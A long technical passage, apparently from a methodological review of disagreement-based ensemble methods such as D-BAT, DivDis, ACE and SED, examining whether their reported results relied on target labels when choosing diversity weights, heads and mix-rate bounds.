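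In each of the three synthetic datasets, an easy feature and a harder one both predict every source label. One dataset pairs a digit's color with its shape. The other two place a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture, which shows clothing in one dataset and a vehicle in the other. Pagliardini and colleagues made the easy feature random in both the validation and test data, so the validation labels are target labels. They don't list the values of α they tried on these datasets, but they did use validation accuracy to choose which network to report. This hardly matters on the colored digits, where D-BAT scored 90.2% and ordinary training 12.3%, because a few labels would be enough to detect a gap that wide. It matters more on the version of the vehicle dataset whose unlabeled images contained no cars or trucks, where D-BAT scored 58.0% and guessing gives 50%. Reducing the standard error to half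 of that difference takes about 150 labels.

### DivDis

Lee and colleagues state how many labels they use to choose a head: 16 in most experiments, and one on the two-dimensional toy task and on MNIST-CIFAR, another pairing of digits with vehicles. Their control shows that the labels help only if training has already produced a good head to choose. On Waterbirds-CC, an ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8% accuracy in the worst group, an ordinary ensemble with DivDis's selection procedure reached 36.0%, and DivDis itself reached 82.4%.

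The origin of the diversity weight, λ1, is less clear because Lee and colleagues don't explain how they chose it. Their hyperparameter table lists a value of 10 for the toy task, MNIST-CIFAR, chest X-rays, Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, a set of tasks on photographs of faces. It lists 1,000 for MultiNLI-CC, in which a classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another and words such as "never" indicate a contradiction. Using the same value on so many tasks suggests that they did not tune it separately for each. The CelebA-CC results also suggest this, because the four reported pairs of attributes include one on which an older method, Group DRO, beat DivDis by 83.7% to 67.1% in the worst group. However, the increase to 1,000 suggests that 10 worked badly on MultiNLI-CC, and the paper doesn't identify the data that would have shown this.

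The choice of λ2, the weight on the optional term, is less of a problem on the completely correlated tasks because the paper reports results with and without the term, so readers don't have to trust the choice. The table has no entry for Camelyon17, where DivDis reached 90.4%.

On the original Waterbirds, with its 240 exceptions, the use of target labels is explicit. Lee and colleagues tried 16 combinations of λ1 and λ2, using four values of each. Choosing by worst-group accuracy on target data, which requires background annotations, gave 85.6% worst-group accuracy at test time. Choosing by average target accuracy, which requires only class labels, gave 81.0%, or 4.6 points less. The paper's introduction claims that DivDis improves worst-group accuracy by over 15% when tuned without spurious attribute annotations. This claim compares the 81.0% with the 62.5% that *Just Train Twice* reached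 when tuned on average accuracy, and both figures still depend on class labels for tuning. The paper acknowledges this and argues that labeled source data could replace those labels.

The paper also reports results on collages of four small pictures that all predict the source label. To test whether DivDis had learned all four features, Lee and colleagues measured every head on a separate test set for each feature and reported the highest accuracy. With four heads, these accuracies ranged from 99.4% for handwritten digits to 53.4% for CIFAR photographs, where guessing would give about 50%. This is a reasonable way to check whether some head has learned a feature, but it uses the test labels to pick the head, so the figures are not what a user would get after choosing a head with a few labels.

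### Later comparisons and an earlier method

Benoit and colleagues retrained DivDis and D-BAT with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. For DivDis, they tried diversity weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. For D-BAT, they tried weights of 0.0001 and 0.1, each with 30 and with 100 passes through the training data. They chose among these settings by validation accuracy. They state only that the splits come from WILDS and the two original papers, so readers have to check those sources to learn that the validation images for Waterbirds and Office-Home come from the test distribution. For Camelyon17, they reused the best settings from the original papers, so their results also depend on any labels used to find those settings.

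They say more directly that an oracle chooses the head, and explain that they wanted to study whether training produces a good head at all. In their full results for D-BAT, however, they always report the second network. That rule needs no labels, but it relies on knowing that the feature ordinary training finds first is the wrong one.

Benoit and colleagues' results for DivDis also show why data augmentation belongs on the list of choices. With the usual pretrained ResNet-50, DivDis reached 70.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC, well below the original 82.4%. They had switched off DivDis's default augmentation to make the comparison with D-BAT fair, and had used a different build of the dataset. Either change might account for much of the gap, and neither involves target labels.

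Oracle tuning can strengthen a negative finding. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues varied how often the digit and the vehicle agreed in the unlabeled images, and found that each method did well only near its preferred mix rate. To check whether a better α would help at other mix rates, they chose the best α separately for each one, using labeled validation images in which digit and vehicle were independent, as in the test data. The pattern remained even though the target labels gave the methods an advantage.

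*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) extends D-BAT to ImageNet with a method called SED. SED needs no unlabeled target images because it makes the networks disagree on training images that are hard for the ensemble. For each test set, the paper reports the accuracy of the single network that scores highest on that test set, and calls this "oracle selection". It also reports the accuracy from averaging the networks' predictions, a method that needs no labels.

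Comparing both figures shows that oracle selection can change which method scores higher. On Waterbirds, with ensembles of four, DivDis reached 87.2% in the worst group under oracle selection and 78.3% under averaging, while SED reached about 83% and 80.6%. DivDis therefore does better only if someone can identify its best head. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the best of 50 SED networks scored 39.0%, but averaging all 50 gave 50.6%. An oracle result is therefore an upper limit only for users who must pick a single network.

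The paper gives less information about the diversity weight, which ranged from 0 to 5 with no stated rule for choosing it. Rubinstein and colleagues also tested whether disagreement can be used to detect images from outside the training distribution. They state in their table captions that they picked the ensembles with the best detection performance on the evaluation sets. The SED ensemble they picked for detecting corrupted images classified only 1.0% of ordinary ImageNet validation images correctly. Its detection score was achieved by tuning for those sets and ignoring accuracy, so a user who had to set the weight beforehand should expect a lower score.

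Most of these papers compare their methods with one that Teney and colleagues published in 2021. It trains many classifiers and penalizes them when their predictions depend on the input in similar ways. Rubinstein and colleagues cite it as a precedent for oracle selection. Pagliardini and colleagues reran it on pairs of handwritten digits with two settings, one of which gave the best compromise between ordinary accuracy and accuracy with the easy feature randomized. The rerun therefore benefited from target labels too. D-BAT still did better, but the rerun used only two classifiers, while Teney and colleagues had used up to 96. Lee and colleagues reran the method on Waterbirds-CC and got 33.4% in the worst group, slightly below an ordinary ensemble, but they didn't say how they had tuned it. Neither rerun shows how Teney and colleagues set the penalty in their own experiments. An audit should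 also check how the baselines were tuned, because a well-tuned method can easily beat a baseline that wasn't tuned well.

### Knowledge of the target data that no label count includes

Choosing the unlabeled images can require information that isn't included in the label count. Like the Stanford HAI example, the DivDis experiment on chest X-rays involves collapsed lungs and the drains that treat them. Lee and colleagues sampled the unlabeled images so that half showed a drain, which required knowing which images contained drains. That information is a group annotation, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds, and it isn't part of the 16 class labels used to choose a head.

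The benefit was small in this case. It was measured by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. DivDis raised AUC from 0.717 to 0.737 for sick patients without a drain, but AUC fell from 0.904 to 0.902 for those with one. Pseudo-labeling, which trains a network on its own predictions for unlabeled images, reached 0.721 for patients without a drain. The experiment doesn't show how DivDis would perform on X-rays as they arrive from a hospital, where the share of patients with drains isn't controlled.

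The same question applies to the synthetic datasets of Pagliardini and colleagues. In one test of D-BAT without target images, the classifier learns the digits 0 to 4, each in its own color, and the networks are trained to disagree on the digits 5 to 9 in random colors. D-BAT scores 90.1%, almost as high as with real target images. This requires no labels for the digits 5 to 9, but whoever builds the dataset has to know that color is the feature to randomize. Waterbirds provides the same advantage, because its creators balanced the backgrounds in the validation images.

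Benoit and colleagues suggest deliberately using knowledge of the mix rate, either by collecting unlabeled data with a mix rate that suits the method or by combining the two diversity losses according to an estimate of the mix rate. Both suggestions are sensible, but each requires the user to know something about how often the intended and unintended features disagree. If that knowledge comes from inspecting labeled target images, those labels should be counted among the target labels used.

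### Disclosed, unspecified and undisclosed use

It would be unfair to treat these cases alike. Use of target labels is *disclosed* if the authors say which labels decided a choice, even if they don't count them. It is *unspecified* if they give a value or a range of values without saying how they chose it. It is *undisclosed* if other evidence, such as the code, shows that target labels decided a choice the authors present as made without them.

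| Experiment | Choice | Candidates | What decided it | Target labels? | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT, Waterbirds | α | 6 | Validation images from the test distribution | Yes | Disclosed, not counted |
| D-BAT, Office-Home | α | 7 | Validation images from the test domain | Yes | Disclosed, not counted |
| D-BAT, Camelyon17 | α | 6 | Labeled images from another hospital | No, but labels beyond the source data | Disclosed, not counted |
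| D-BAT, synthetic sets | α | Not given | Not given | Unknown | Unspecified |
| D-BAT, synthetic sets | Head | 2 | Validation images with the easy feature randomized | Yes | Disclosed, not counted |
| DivDis, most tasks | Head | 2 | Usually 16 target labels | Yes | Disclosed and counted |
| DivDis, Waterbirds | λ1 and λ2 | 16 pairs | Average or worst-group target accuracy | Yes | Disclosed, not counted |
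| DivDis, completely correlated tasks | λ1 | Not given | Not given | Unknown | Unspecified |
| DivDis, Camelyon17 | λ1 and λ2 | Not given | Not given | Unknown | Unspecified |
| DivDis, collages | Head for each feature | 2 or 4 | Accuracy on each test set | Yes | Disclosed, not counted |
| DivDis, chest X-rays | Unlabeled images | Not applicable | Drain annotations | Group annotations | Disclosed, not counted |
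| DivDis retrained by Benoit and colleagues, Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home | Diversity weight | 3 | Validation splits from earlier work | Yes | Disclosed by reference |
| D-BAT retrained by Benoit and colleagues, Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home | α and training length | 4 pairs | Validation splits from earlier work | Yes | Disclosed by reference |
| SED, ImageNet | Diversity weight | 0 to 5 | Not given | Unknown | Unspecified |
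| SED, ImageNet | Single network | 5 or 50 | Accuracy on each test set | Yes | Disclosed, beside a label-free result |

No use of target labels in the table counts as undisclosed, but a reader can easily miss some of them. For example, the main results table for D-BAT accurately describes the test data available in training as "unlabelled", and the main text says that validation accuracy picks the better network. Only the appendix says that the validation images come from the test distribution on five of the six datasets. Pagliardini and colleagues mention in their introduction that picking one network requires some labeled data from the task where people will use it. They don't say how much, and on Waterbirds the validation split has 75 times as many labels as the DivDis paper reports using to choose a head.

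A result is harder to judge when the paper doesn't say how it chose a setting. The λ1 of 1,000 on MultiNLI-CC, for example, could have been chosen using target labels, source accuracy or the training curves. A reader should ask the authors or rerun the experiment, and until then should not assume either that the result is label-free or that it was tuned on target labels.

Lee and colleagues defend using 16 target labels to choose a head by pointing out that earlier methods, including *Just Train Twice*, tune their hyperparameters on labeled target data. They argue that their choice of head therefore uses no information that those methods lacked. This is a fair defence of the comparison, since on Waterbirds *Just Train Twice* uses the class and background of every validation image, which is much more information than 16 class labels. But the defence covers only the choice of head. If Lee and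 colleagues also used target labels to set λ1 on the completely correlated tasks, then 16 is an undercount. The defence also doesn't settle the comparison between DivDis and domain adaptation methods on Camelyon17, because the paper doesn't report how the hyperparameters were set for either.

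## Setting the diversity weight from labeled source data

Every user of these methods already has labeled source data, so nobody would need target labels to choose the diversity weight if accuracy on held-out source data were enough. Lee and colleagues report evidence that it is enough for DivDis. Their evidence comes from source data that contain exceptions to the spurious correlation, and the argument that source accuracy is enough fails when there are no exceptions.

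### What too small or too large a weight does

With a weight of zero, nothing stops the second head from copying the first, but too large a weight favors a second head that reverses the first. In the earlier example of four target photographs of cows and camels, the first head classifies by background, and every head gives probability 0.9 to the class it favors. A second head that classifies by animal has a source loss of −ln 0.9, or 0.11, and an average D-BAT agreement of 0.96. A second head that reverses the first has a source loss of −ln 0.1, or 2.30, but an agreement of only 0.20. The reversed head therefore has the lower total loss once 0.76 · α exceeds 2.20, or when α is above about 2.9. If the animal and the background gave different labels for only 5% of the target photographs, this limit would fall to about 1.5.

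Both limits are far above the one millionth that Pagliardini and colleagues chose for Camelyon17. A likely reason for their small value is a shortcut that they name as a limitation of D-BAT. A network that can tell target photographs from source photographs can reverse the first head's answers on the target photographs alone. Such a head would have a source loss of 0.11 and an agreement of 0.20, so its total loss would be lower than the animal head's at every positive α. Lowering α weakens the pull towards the shortcut during training but doesn't change which head has the lower loss.

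This fits Pagliardini and colleagues' explanation for the wide range of their α values. The large networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 needed a lower α than the much smaller LeNet. The unlabeled images in Camelyon17 also resemble the source images, which makes strong disagreement more harmful.

Benoit and colleagues used LeNet on the paired images of digits and vehicles, where larger weights generally gave better test accuracy. In their main runs on these images, they set the weight to 50 for DivDis and to 5 for D-BAT, which is five million times the value chosen for Camelyon17.

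Pagliardini and colleagues also plot the second D-BAT network's test accuracy on Camelyon17 against α, with the best ordinary network for comparison. The curve helps explain the method, but using it to choose α would be oracle selection, because every point requires test labels.

Some related methods seem less sensitive to this weight. *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training* (2023) trains classifiers on their own predictions with the help of a diverse ensemble. On the Mushrooms dataset, it varied the diversity weight from 0 to 2. Almost every positive value helped when the labeled examples were a biased sample, and diversity did no harm when they were not. But the positive values tested differ by a factor of only four, so the result provides little evidence about a search that spans a factor of a million.

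### The evidence from DivDis

Lee and colleagues tested their claim on the original Waterbirds, with its 240 exceptions. They combined four values of λ1 (1, 10, 100 and 1,000) with four values of λ2, the weight on the label-distribution term (0.1, 1, 10 and 100). For each of the 16 combinations they averaged three runs and measured three accuracies on held-out data:

- average accuracy on source data, which requires only source labels
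- average accuracy on target data, which requires target labels
- worst-group accuracy on target data, which also requires group annotations

The three accuracies rose and fell together across the grid, and choosing settings by source accuracy gave nearly the best worst-group accuracy. A second grid, on CelebA face photographs, showed a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues conclude that labeled source data are enough to tune DivDis.

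They also compare DivDis with *Just Train Twice* (JTT), CVaR DRO and LfF, three methods that train without group annotations. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and tuning rule | DivDis | JTT | LfF | CVaR DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | 85.6 | 86.7 | 78.0 | 75.9 |
| Waterbirds, tuned on average | 81.0 | 62.5 | 44.1 | 62.0 |
| CelebA, tuned on worst group | 55.0 | 81.1 | 77.2 | 64.4 |
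| CelebA, tuned on average | 55.0 | 40.6 | 24.4 | 36.1 |

On Waterbirds, DivDis loses 4.6 points when tuned without group annotations, while JTT loses 24.2. That is an advantage for anyone who can label target images but doesn't know which unintended feature to look for. But the average accuracy used for this tuning is still measured with target labels. The table has no row for tuning on source accuracy, so the grids are the only evidence for it. A user who tuned on source accuracy would still need the 16 target labels that DivDis uses to choose a head.

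The CelebA result is weaker support than it looks. DivDis scores 55.0% under both rules, which Lee and colleagues count as robustness to the choice of hyperparameters. But even tuning on worst-group accuracy itself found nothing better, and this score is 26 points below JTT, so DivDis may be insensitive to its settings because none of them works well. CelebA's standard training, validation and test splits also contain the groups in nearly the same proportions. If the CelebA grid used those splits, average source accuracy and average target accuracy were almost the same measurement, so we would expect them to agree.

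### Why the claim depends on exceptions

On the original Waterbirds, a perfect background classifier scores 95% on source data and a perfect bird classifier scores 100%, so source accuracy can tell them apart. Let a be a classifier's accuracy on images that follow the pattern and e its accuracy on the exceptions. Then, approximately,

source accuracy = 0.95a + 0.05e

target accuracy = 0.50a + 0.50e

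A weight that ruins the classifier lowers both a and e, so source and target accuracy both fall. But when a weight raises one and lowers the other, source and target accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose that a larger weight raises e from 70% to 80% and lowers a from 98% to 97%. Target accuracy rises by 4.5 points but source accuracy falls by 0.45 points, so choosing by source accuracy selects the smaller weight, which is worse on the target.

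Sampling error adds to the problem. The Waterbirds validation images are target data, so a user has to take held-out source images from the training set. Setting aside a fifth of it gives 959 images, with about 48 exceptions, only 11 of them waterbirds on land. At an accuracy of 97%, the standard error is about half a point, which is small enough to detect the five-point gap between a background classifier and a bird classifier but too large to choose between two reasonable weights.

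The three accuracies may agree so well across the grid because the grid, with values of λ1 up to 1,000, included some weights that damaged the fit to the source data. A few such weights would lower all three accuracies at once and produce a high correlation, even if source accuracy ranked the remaining weights poorly. Anyone who repeats the experiment should therefore also report the correlation among only the weights that fit the source data well.

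Under complete correlation there are no exceptions, so source accuracy is a and no longer helps set the weight. Daniels and colleagues raise this objection to the DivDis claim. Lee and colleagues make much the same point when they explain that predictions on source data, whether training or held-out, can't distinguish between functions that are all nearly optimal there. On Waterbirds-CC, a single ordinary network reached 7.0% accuracy in the worst group and DivDis reached 82.4%, yet a classifier of either kind could score close to 100% on held-out source images. If anything, source accuracy favors a weight of zero, because the disagreement term can only compete with the source loss for the network's capacity.

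Another experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that source accuracy becomes informative as the disagreement term becomes less necessary. They trained on the paired digits and vehicles and gradually replaced the correlated source images with uncorrelated ones. With complete correlation, ordinary training identified the vehicle no better than chance, while DivDis scored over 75%. As the share of uncorrelated images grew, the two methods' accuracies converged. Exceptions to the correlation help a user tune the weight, but they also help an ordinary classifier learn which feature to use. In the original Waterbirds, with 5% exceptions, source accuracy is somewhat informative and ordinary training still does badly in the worst group.

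### Source loss and test error under complete correlation

Daniels and colleagues measured how well source validation loss predicts test error on five datasets with complete correlation. They appear to have compared checkpoints within training runs, since they left out the one dataset on which they did not use early stopping. The correlation between the two measures was strongly positive for D-BAT, which means that the checkpoint with the lowest source loss is usually a good one. It was roughly zero for DivDis and negative for their own method, ACE, so choosing an ACE checkpoint by lowest source loss would tend to pick a bad one. The D-BAT result may not hold for all target data, because the figure's caption qualifies it with an unfinished condition about the mix rate.

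A two-dimensional experiment by Benoit and colleagues suggests why D-BAT and DivDis differ. They fixed the first head on the unintended feature and trained a small network as the second. The two concepts agreed on none, a quarter or half of the unlabeled points. Whenever they agreed on some points, the D-BAT term conflicted with the source labels and the second head misclassified source points. The DivDis term did not conflict with the labels. Too much disagreement therefore visibly raises the source loss in D-BAT but may not raise it in DivDis. The negative correlation for ACE is harder to explain. Perhaps heads that have separated fit the source labels slightly less well than heads that both still rely on the easy feature.

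The absence of a correlation for DivDis seems to contradict the grids, but the two experiments asked different questions.

| | DivDis grids | Correlations in the ACE paper |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | With exceptions | Complete correlation |
| What varied | λ1 and λ2 | Apparently training time |
| Measure on source data | Accuracy | Loss |
| Measure on target data | Accuracy on the intended label | Error on both concepts |

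Both results can be true. Source accuracy may identify a good weight when the data contain exceptions to the correlation, while source loss does not help decide when to stop if there are none. Neither experiment directly tests the choice of a weight under complete correlation. The best evidence for that case is the argument above that a background classifier loses no source accuracy. By that argument, source accuracy is useful only for excluding weights that spoil the fit.

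### Carrying a weight over from another task

A user who has target labels for an earlier task could tune the weight on that task and reuse it. Daniels and colleagues tuned the weights for each dataset separately, using a criterion computed on unlabeled data, and their values show how much a good weight can vary.

| Dataset | DivDis | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional toy task | 1.0 | 0.3 |
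| Digits with clothing | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| Digits with vehicles | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Waterbirds-CC | 6.0 | 0.15 |
| CelebA-CC | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| MultiNLI-CC, two classes | 64 | 0.1 |

For DivDis, the weight is between 1 and 6 on every task in the table except MultiNLI-CC, the only text task. Lee and colleagues also used a far larger weight there, 1,000 instead of the 10 they used elsewhere, so the same task is unusual in both papers, though the values differ. Text does not always need a large weight, since Daniels and colleagues settled on 3.0 for DivDis in both of their tests of measurement tampering, which use language models.

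The D-BAT weights transfer less well. With ResNets on natural images, Pagliardini and colleagues chose 0.0001 for Waterbirds, 0.00001 for Office-Home and 0.000001 for Camelyon17. Daniels and colleagues used 0.15 on Waterbirds-CC, which is 1,500 times the Waterbirds weight, although the two versions of the dataset differ by only 240 source images. The training differed much more. Pagliardini and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, while Daniels and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer for five passes in total, divided between the two networks. The two groups also selected the weight differently. A published weight is therefore of little use without its training recipe.

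Daniels and colleagues also reused their Waterbirds-CC settings on the original Waterbirds, which directly tests whether the settings transfer. DivDis reached 91.0% average and 67.7% worst-group accuracy, against 84.7% and 51.1% for ordinary training. D-BAT fell to 60.2% and 33.1%, and its results varied greatly between runs. They used source accuracy to choose which D-BAT checkpoint to keep, but choosing a checkpoint can't fix a run if the diversity weight was wrong from the start.

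The weight may not be the only cause of this failure. When Daniels and colleagues gave one head background labels, so that it learned the background properly, D-BAT recovered to 89.6% on average and 50.3% in the worst group. They suggest that the second head benefits from disagreeing with a cleaner first head. If so, a good weight depends partly on what the first head has learned, which a few exceptions in the source data can change.

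The network also affects what the first head learns. Benoit and colleagues showed this with D-BAT on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which they divided into two groups of five. They found two unintended ways of labeling the images, one that a simple fully connected network tends to learn and one that a ResNet-18 tends to learn. Both matched the true labels in the source data. They then changed only the unlabeled images. When the true labels there always contradicted the simple network's labeling and were independent of the ResNet-18's, the simple network scored 89.2% and the ResNet-18 scored 56.7%. When they switched the roles of the two labelings, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. The experiment did not test the transfer of weights, but a weight tuned with one network and one set of unlabeled images still has to work after the same kind of change.

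The most similar task to borrow a weight from may be an artificial version of the user's own. Someone classifying X-rays could set aside some labeled source images to stand in for target data, then add a small mark to every remaining image of a sick patient and to a random half of the images set aside. The mark becomes an unintended feature that predicts every label in training but not in the stand-in target data, so the user can tune the weight with labels they already have. The network, the type of image and the training recipe all stay the same. However, the mark may be much easier to learn than the real unintended feature, and the user chooses the mix rate instead of observing it. This approach should be tested on benchmarks before anyone relies on it.

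### The largest weight that leaves source accuracy intact

Another fallback uses source accuracy as a limit instead of a score. The user raises the weight until held-out source accuracy starts to fall, then goes back one step. This is close to the original reasoning behind D-BAT, which looks for the classifier that disagrees most among those that fit the source data. Daniels and colleagues similarly treat D-BAT's loss as a kind of constraint when they select its checkpoints by source loss, but they don't set the weight this way.

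Detecting new classes poses a similar problem. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) trains several models to disagree about unlabeled inputs from new classes but agree about unlabeled inputs from known ones. The ensemble misses new classes if the models disagree too little, and flags inputs from known classes as new if they disagree too much. Held-out source data can reveal when the models disagree too much because they resemble the inputs from known classes.

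The rule works in the example with four photographs. Source accuracy stays at 100% until α reaches about 2.9, then falls to zero because the reversed head now has the lowest loss. At any positive weight below that, the animal head has the lowest loss of the candidates. The rule fails if the network can tell target photographs from source photographs, because source accuracy then never falls and the rule selects the largest weight on the list. On Camelyon17, Pagliardini and colleagues selected the smallest of six values, so the rule would have selected the same value only if every larger one had visibly lowered source accuracy.

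DivDis has another problem when the two concepts disagree on every unlabeled point, because its objective then favors a diagonal boundary between them. Benoit and colleagues prove this for the two-dimensional task when the first head has learned the unintended concept. The diagonal head classifies every source point correctly but only half of the unlabeled points. It minimizes both parts of the loss at any positive weight, so changing the weight would not help.

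The user also has to decide how large a fall in source accuracy is too large. With 959 held-out images, a drop of half a point could easily be chance, so the user should fix the tolerance in advance and repeat the comparison over several runs. A clear fall is a good reason to reject a weight for either method. If source accuracy stays flat, the weight may be harmless, or it may have made the heads disagree in a way that can't be detected with source data.

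## Setting the diversity weight from unlabeled target data

Under complete correlation, users can tell from source data that a diversity weight is too large, but they need target inputs to tell whether the heads have learned two different concepts. Users of these methods already have those inputs. Daniels and colleagues tune their method, ACE, on a loss that combines labeled source data with unlabeled target data. This loss can rank models well if the user assumes the correct mix rate. Domain adaptation researchers have developed other label-free scores, but most fall well short of oracle selection even on ordinary benchmarks, and complete correlation removes much of the information they rely on.

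### How ACE trains and selects

Like DivDis, ACE trains two heads on a shared network. Each training step works as follows:

1. Both heads learn from a batch of source examples with the usual cross-entropy loss.
2. For each target input in the batch, ACE computes the probability of each kind of disagreement. With cows and camels, one kind is "head 1 says cow, head 2 says camel", and the other is the reverse. The probability of the first kind is p₁(cow) · p₂(camel).
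3. For each kind, ACE ranks the target inputs by this probability and keeps the top k. The user sets a lower bound on the share of target inputs that show this kind of disagreement, and k is the batch size times that bound, rounded down.
4. ACE treats the disagreement as correct on the inputs it kept. For the first kind, it adds −log p₁(cow) − log p₂(camel) to the loss for each one. The other target inputs add nothing.

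Daniels and colleagues mostly use total bounds of 0.1 and 0.5, in versions they call ACE 0.1 and ACE 0.5. If the bound is split evenly between the two kinds, k is 3 or 16 for each kind in a batch of 64 target images. The bound starts at zero and rises every epoch, so at first the heads only have to disagree where it is easiest. D-BAT, by contrast, penalizes agreement on every target input, including a cow on grass, where both concepts should give the same answer.

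Daniels and colleagues choose the diversity weight, the learning rate and the checkpoint using the *total validation loss*, which is the source loss on held-out source data plus the disagreement loss on held-out target inputs. They give the disagreement loss a weight of 1, whatever weight it had in training, so that models trained in different ways get comparable scores. If each model kept its own training weight, small weights would look good simply because the disagreement loss counted for less. The ACE training weights chosen this way ranged from 1 to 8 across six datasets.

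### When the loss can rank models

Daniels and colleagues ask when the true pair of concepts minimizes each disagreement loss, a property they call *proper scoring*. Without it, a wrong pair of heads can score better than the right one. DivDis has this property for two concepts only if they are statistically independent on the target data, and D-BAT has it only at a mix rate of 1. For ACE, the bound for each kind of disagreement must not exceed its true rate. The top k inputs can then all be real disagreements, and the true pair's loss is zero. If the bound is too high, ACE has to select some inputs on which the concepts agree, which increases the loss even for the true pair.

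A mix rate of 0.2 illustrates the difference. Take twenty target photographs: eight cows on grass, eight camels on sand, two cows on sand and two camels on grass. Both animals and both backgrounds appear equally often. If the heads are certain of their answers, the mutual information of the true pair is

0.8 · ln(0.4 / 0.25) + 0.2 · ln(0.1 / 0.25) = 0.19 nats

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. An independent pair scores zero, so the DivDis term is lower for a wrong pair. A head that is independent of the background has to differ from it on half the photographs, while the animal differs from it on only a fifth. If head 1 classifies by background, an independent head 2 must therefore get at least 30% of the animals wrong, or six photographs out of twenty.

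The next table compares four candidates for head 2. Head 1 again classifies by background, and both heads give probability 0.9 to the class they predict. At this lower confidence, the mutual information of the true pair is 0.08 instead of 0.19. The source loss is calculated as if head 2 treats source and target photographs alike, and the ACE loss is an average over the selected photographs.

| Head 2 | Source loss | DivDis term | D-BAT term | ACE 0.1 term | ACE 0.5 term |
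|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by the animal | 0.11 | 0.08 | 1.41 | 0.21 | 1.53 |
| Copies head 1 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.71 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Independent of head 1, six wrong | 0.93 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Reverses head 1 | 2.30 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Adding the source loss helps a good deal. At a weight of 1, the DivDis total is 0.18 for the animal head and 0.93 for the independent head, so it correctly ranks the animal head first. The independent head would rank first only at a weight above about 11. ACE 0.1 also ranks the animal head first, by a wide margin. ACE 0.5 ranks the independent head first, with a total of 1.14 against 1.63 for the animal head, because its bound is too high for these photographs.

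D-BAT also ranks the animal head first at this confidence, but its score gets worse as the heads become more certain. Raising the confidence to 0.99 increases the D-BAT term for the animal head from 1.41 to 3.14, even though all the answers are still right. This makes the term a bad measure for comparing checkpoints, since confidence usually grows during training.

The source loss does not protect against wrong heads if the network can distinguish target photographs from source photographs. Every head in the table could then have a source loss of 0.11. The DivDis total would be lowest for the independent head, and the D-BAT total would be lowest for the reversed head. ACE 0.1 would give the animal, independent and reversed heads the same score. Its condition allows such ties because it guarantees only that no wrong pair scores better than the true one. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge this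 limitation and suggest using domain-adaptation techniques that make source and target look more alike to the network.

Class proportions also affect the DivDis condition. If one concept assigns a share p of the target inputs to the first class and the other assigns a share q, independence implies a mix rate of p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is 0.5 for balanced classes but can differ greatly for unbalanced ones. Daniels and colleagues built versions of CelebA-CC with several mix rates, and the class proportions changed too. Independence implies the actual mix rate in the 0.75 version, so DivDis has the right objective there, but it implies 0.40 in the version with a mix rate of 0.1.

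### How well total validation loss tracked test error

Daniels and colleagues measured the correlation between total validation loss and test error on five datasets with complete correlation, using three random seeds.

| Method | Total validation loss and test error |
|---|---|
| ACE | Almost perfectly correlated |
| DivDis | Strength depends on the mix rate |
| D-BAT | Strength depends on the mix rate |

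For all three methods, the correlation was good when the target data matched the method's assumption about the mix rate, which agrees with the theory. For ACE, this is a large improvement over source loss alone, which was negatively correlated with test error. These results are the best evidence so far that tuning a disagreement-based method without target labels is possible.

A score can correlate strongly with accuracy and still select a poor model. If the comparison includes early checkpoints, before the heads have separated, any score that improves during training will correlate with accuracy, but a user needs the score to pick the best of the good models. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) give an example from Office-Home in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. One score had a rank correlation with accuracy of 84.5 out of 100,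 but only 24.7 when they gave more weight to models with a high score or high accuracy. Many of the models it ranked highly had nearly the same score, but their accuracies ranged from 40% to 70%. The ACE correlations would be more convincing with a similar weighting, or with the accuracy lost by choosing the lowest-loss model instead of the best one.

The good results for ACE also don't carry over to D-BAT. On the original Waterbirds, Daniels and colleagues found that choosing D-BAT models by validation loss worked extremely badly. They suspect the models had overfitted to the disagreement loss, and chose them by source accuracy instead.

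### Where target information still enters ACE

ACE needs no target labels to choose the diversity weight, but several other decisions in the experiments depended on information that a user may not have.

The bound on the mix rate matters most. On the original Waterbirds, ACE 0.5 reached 70.9% worst-group accuracy, slightly better than DivDis, but ACE 0.1 reached 53.9%, barely above the 51.1% from ordinary training. The true mix rate in the Waterbirds validation images is 0.5, so ACE 0.5 used exactly the right bound. A user who guessed 0.1 would have satisfied the condition for proper scoring but lost most of the benefit.

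Daniels and colleagues propose estimating the bound by training ACE with many bounds and comparing the total validation losses. The loss should stay about the same until the bound passes the true mix rate, then rise. In the example above, the ACE term for the animal head rises from 0.21 to 1.53 between bounds of 0.1 and 0.5. The user then takes the highest bound that doesn't raise the loss much. The signal was very strong on two synthetic image datasets and moderate on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC.

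"Much" has to be defined, and defining it involved target labels. Daniels and colleagues set the cutoff at the 20th percentile of the estimated validation losses, and they say they chose it using oracle information about the mix rate and test performance. They consider the rule ad hoc and recommend testing it on other datasets. The paper also describes the cutoff as 20% of the range of validation losses, which is a different rule. Applying the cutoff requires no labels, but the method for choosing the bound doesn't count as label-free throughout until someone tests a fixed cutoff on new data.

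The loss also comes in two versions, one with a separate bound for each kind of disagreement and one with a combined bound. Daniels and colleagues used separate bounds on the three datasets with balanced classes and a combined bound on the three without, and found that the choice had a large effect, which the theory explains. Landbirds on water make up 39% of the Waterbirds validation images, and waterbirds on land only 11%. Separate bounds of 0.25 would therefore break the condition for waterbirds on land, while a combined bound of 0.5 would satisfy it.

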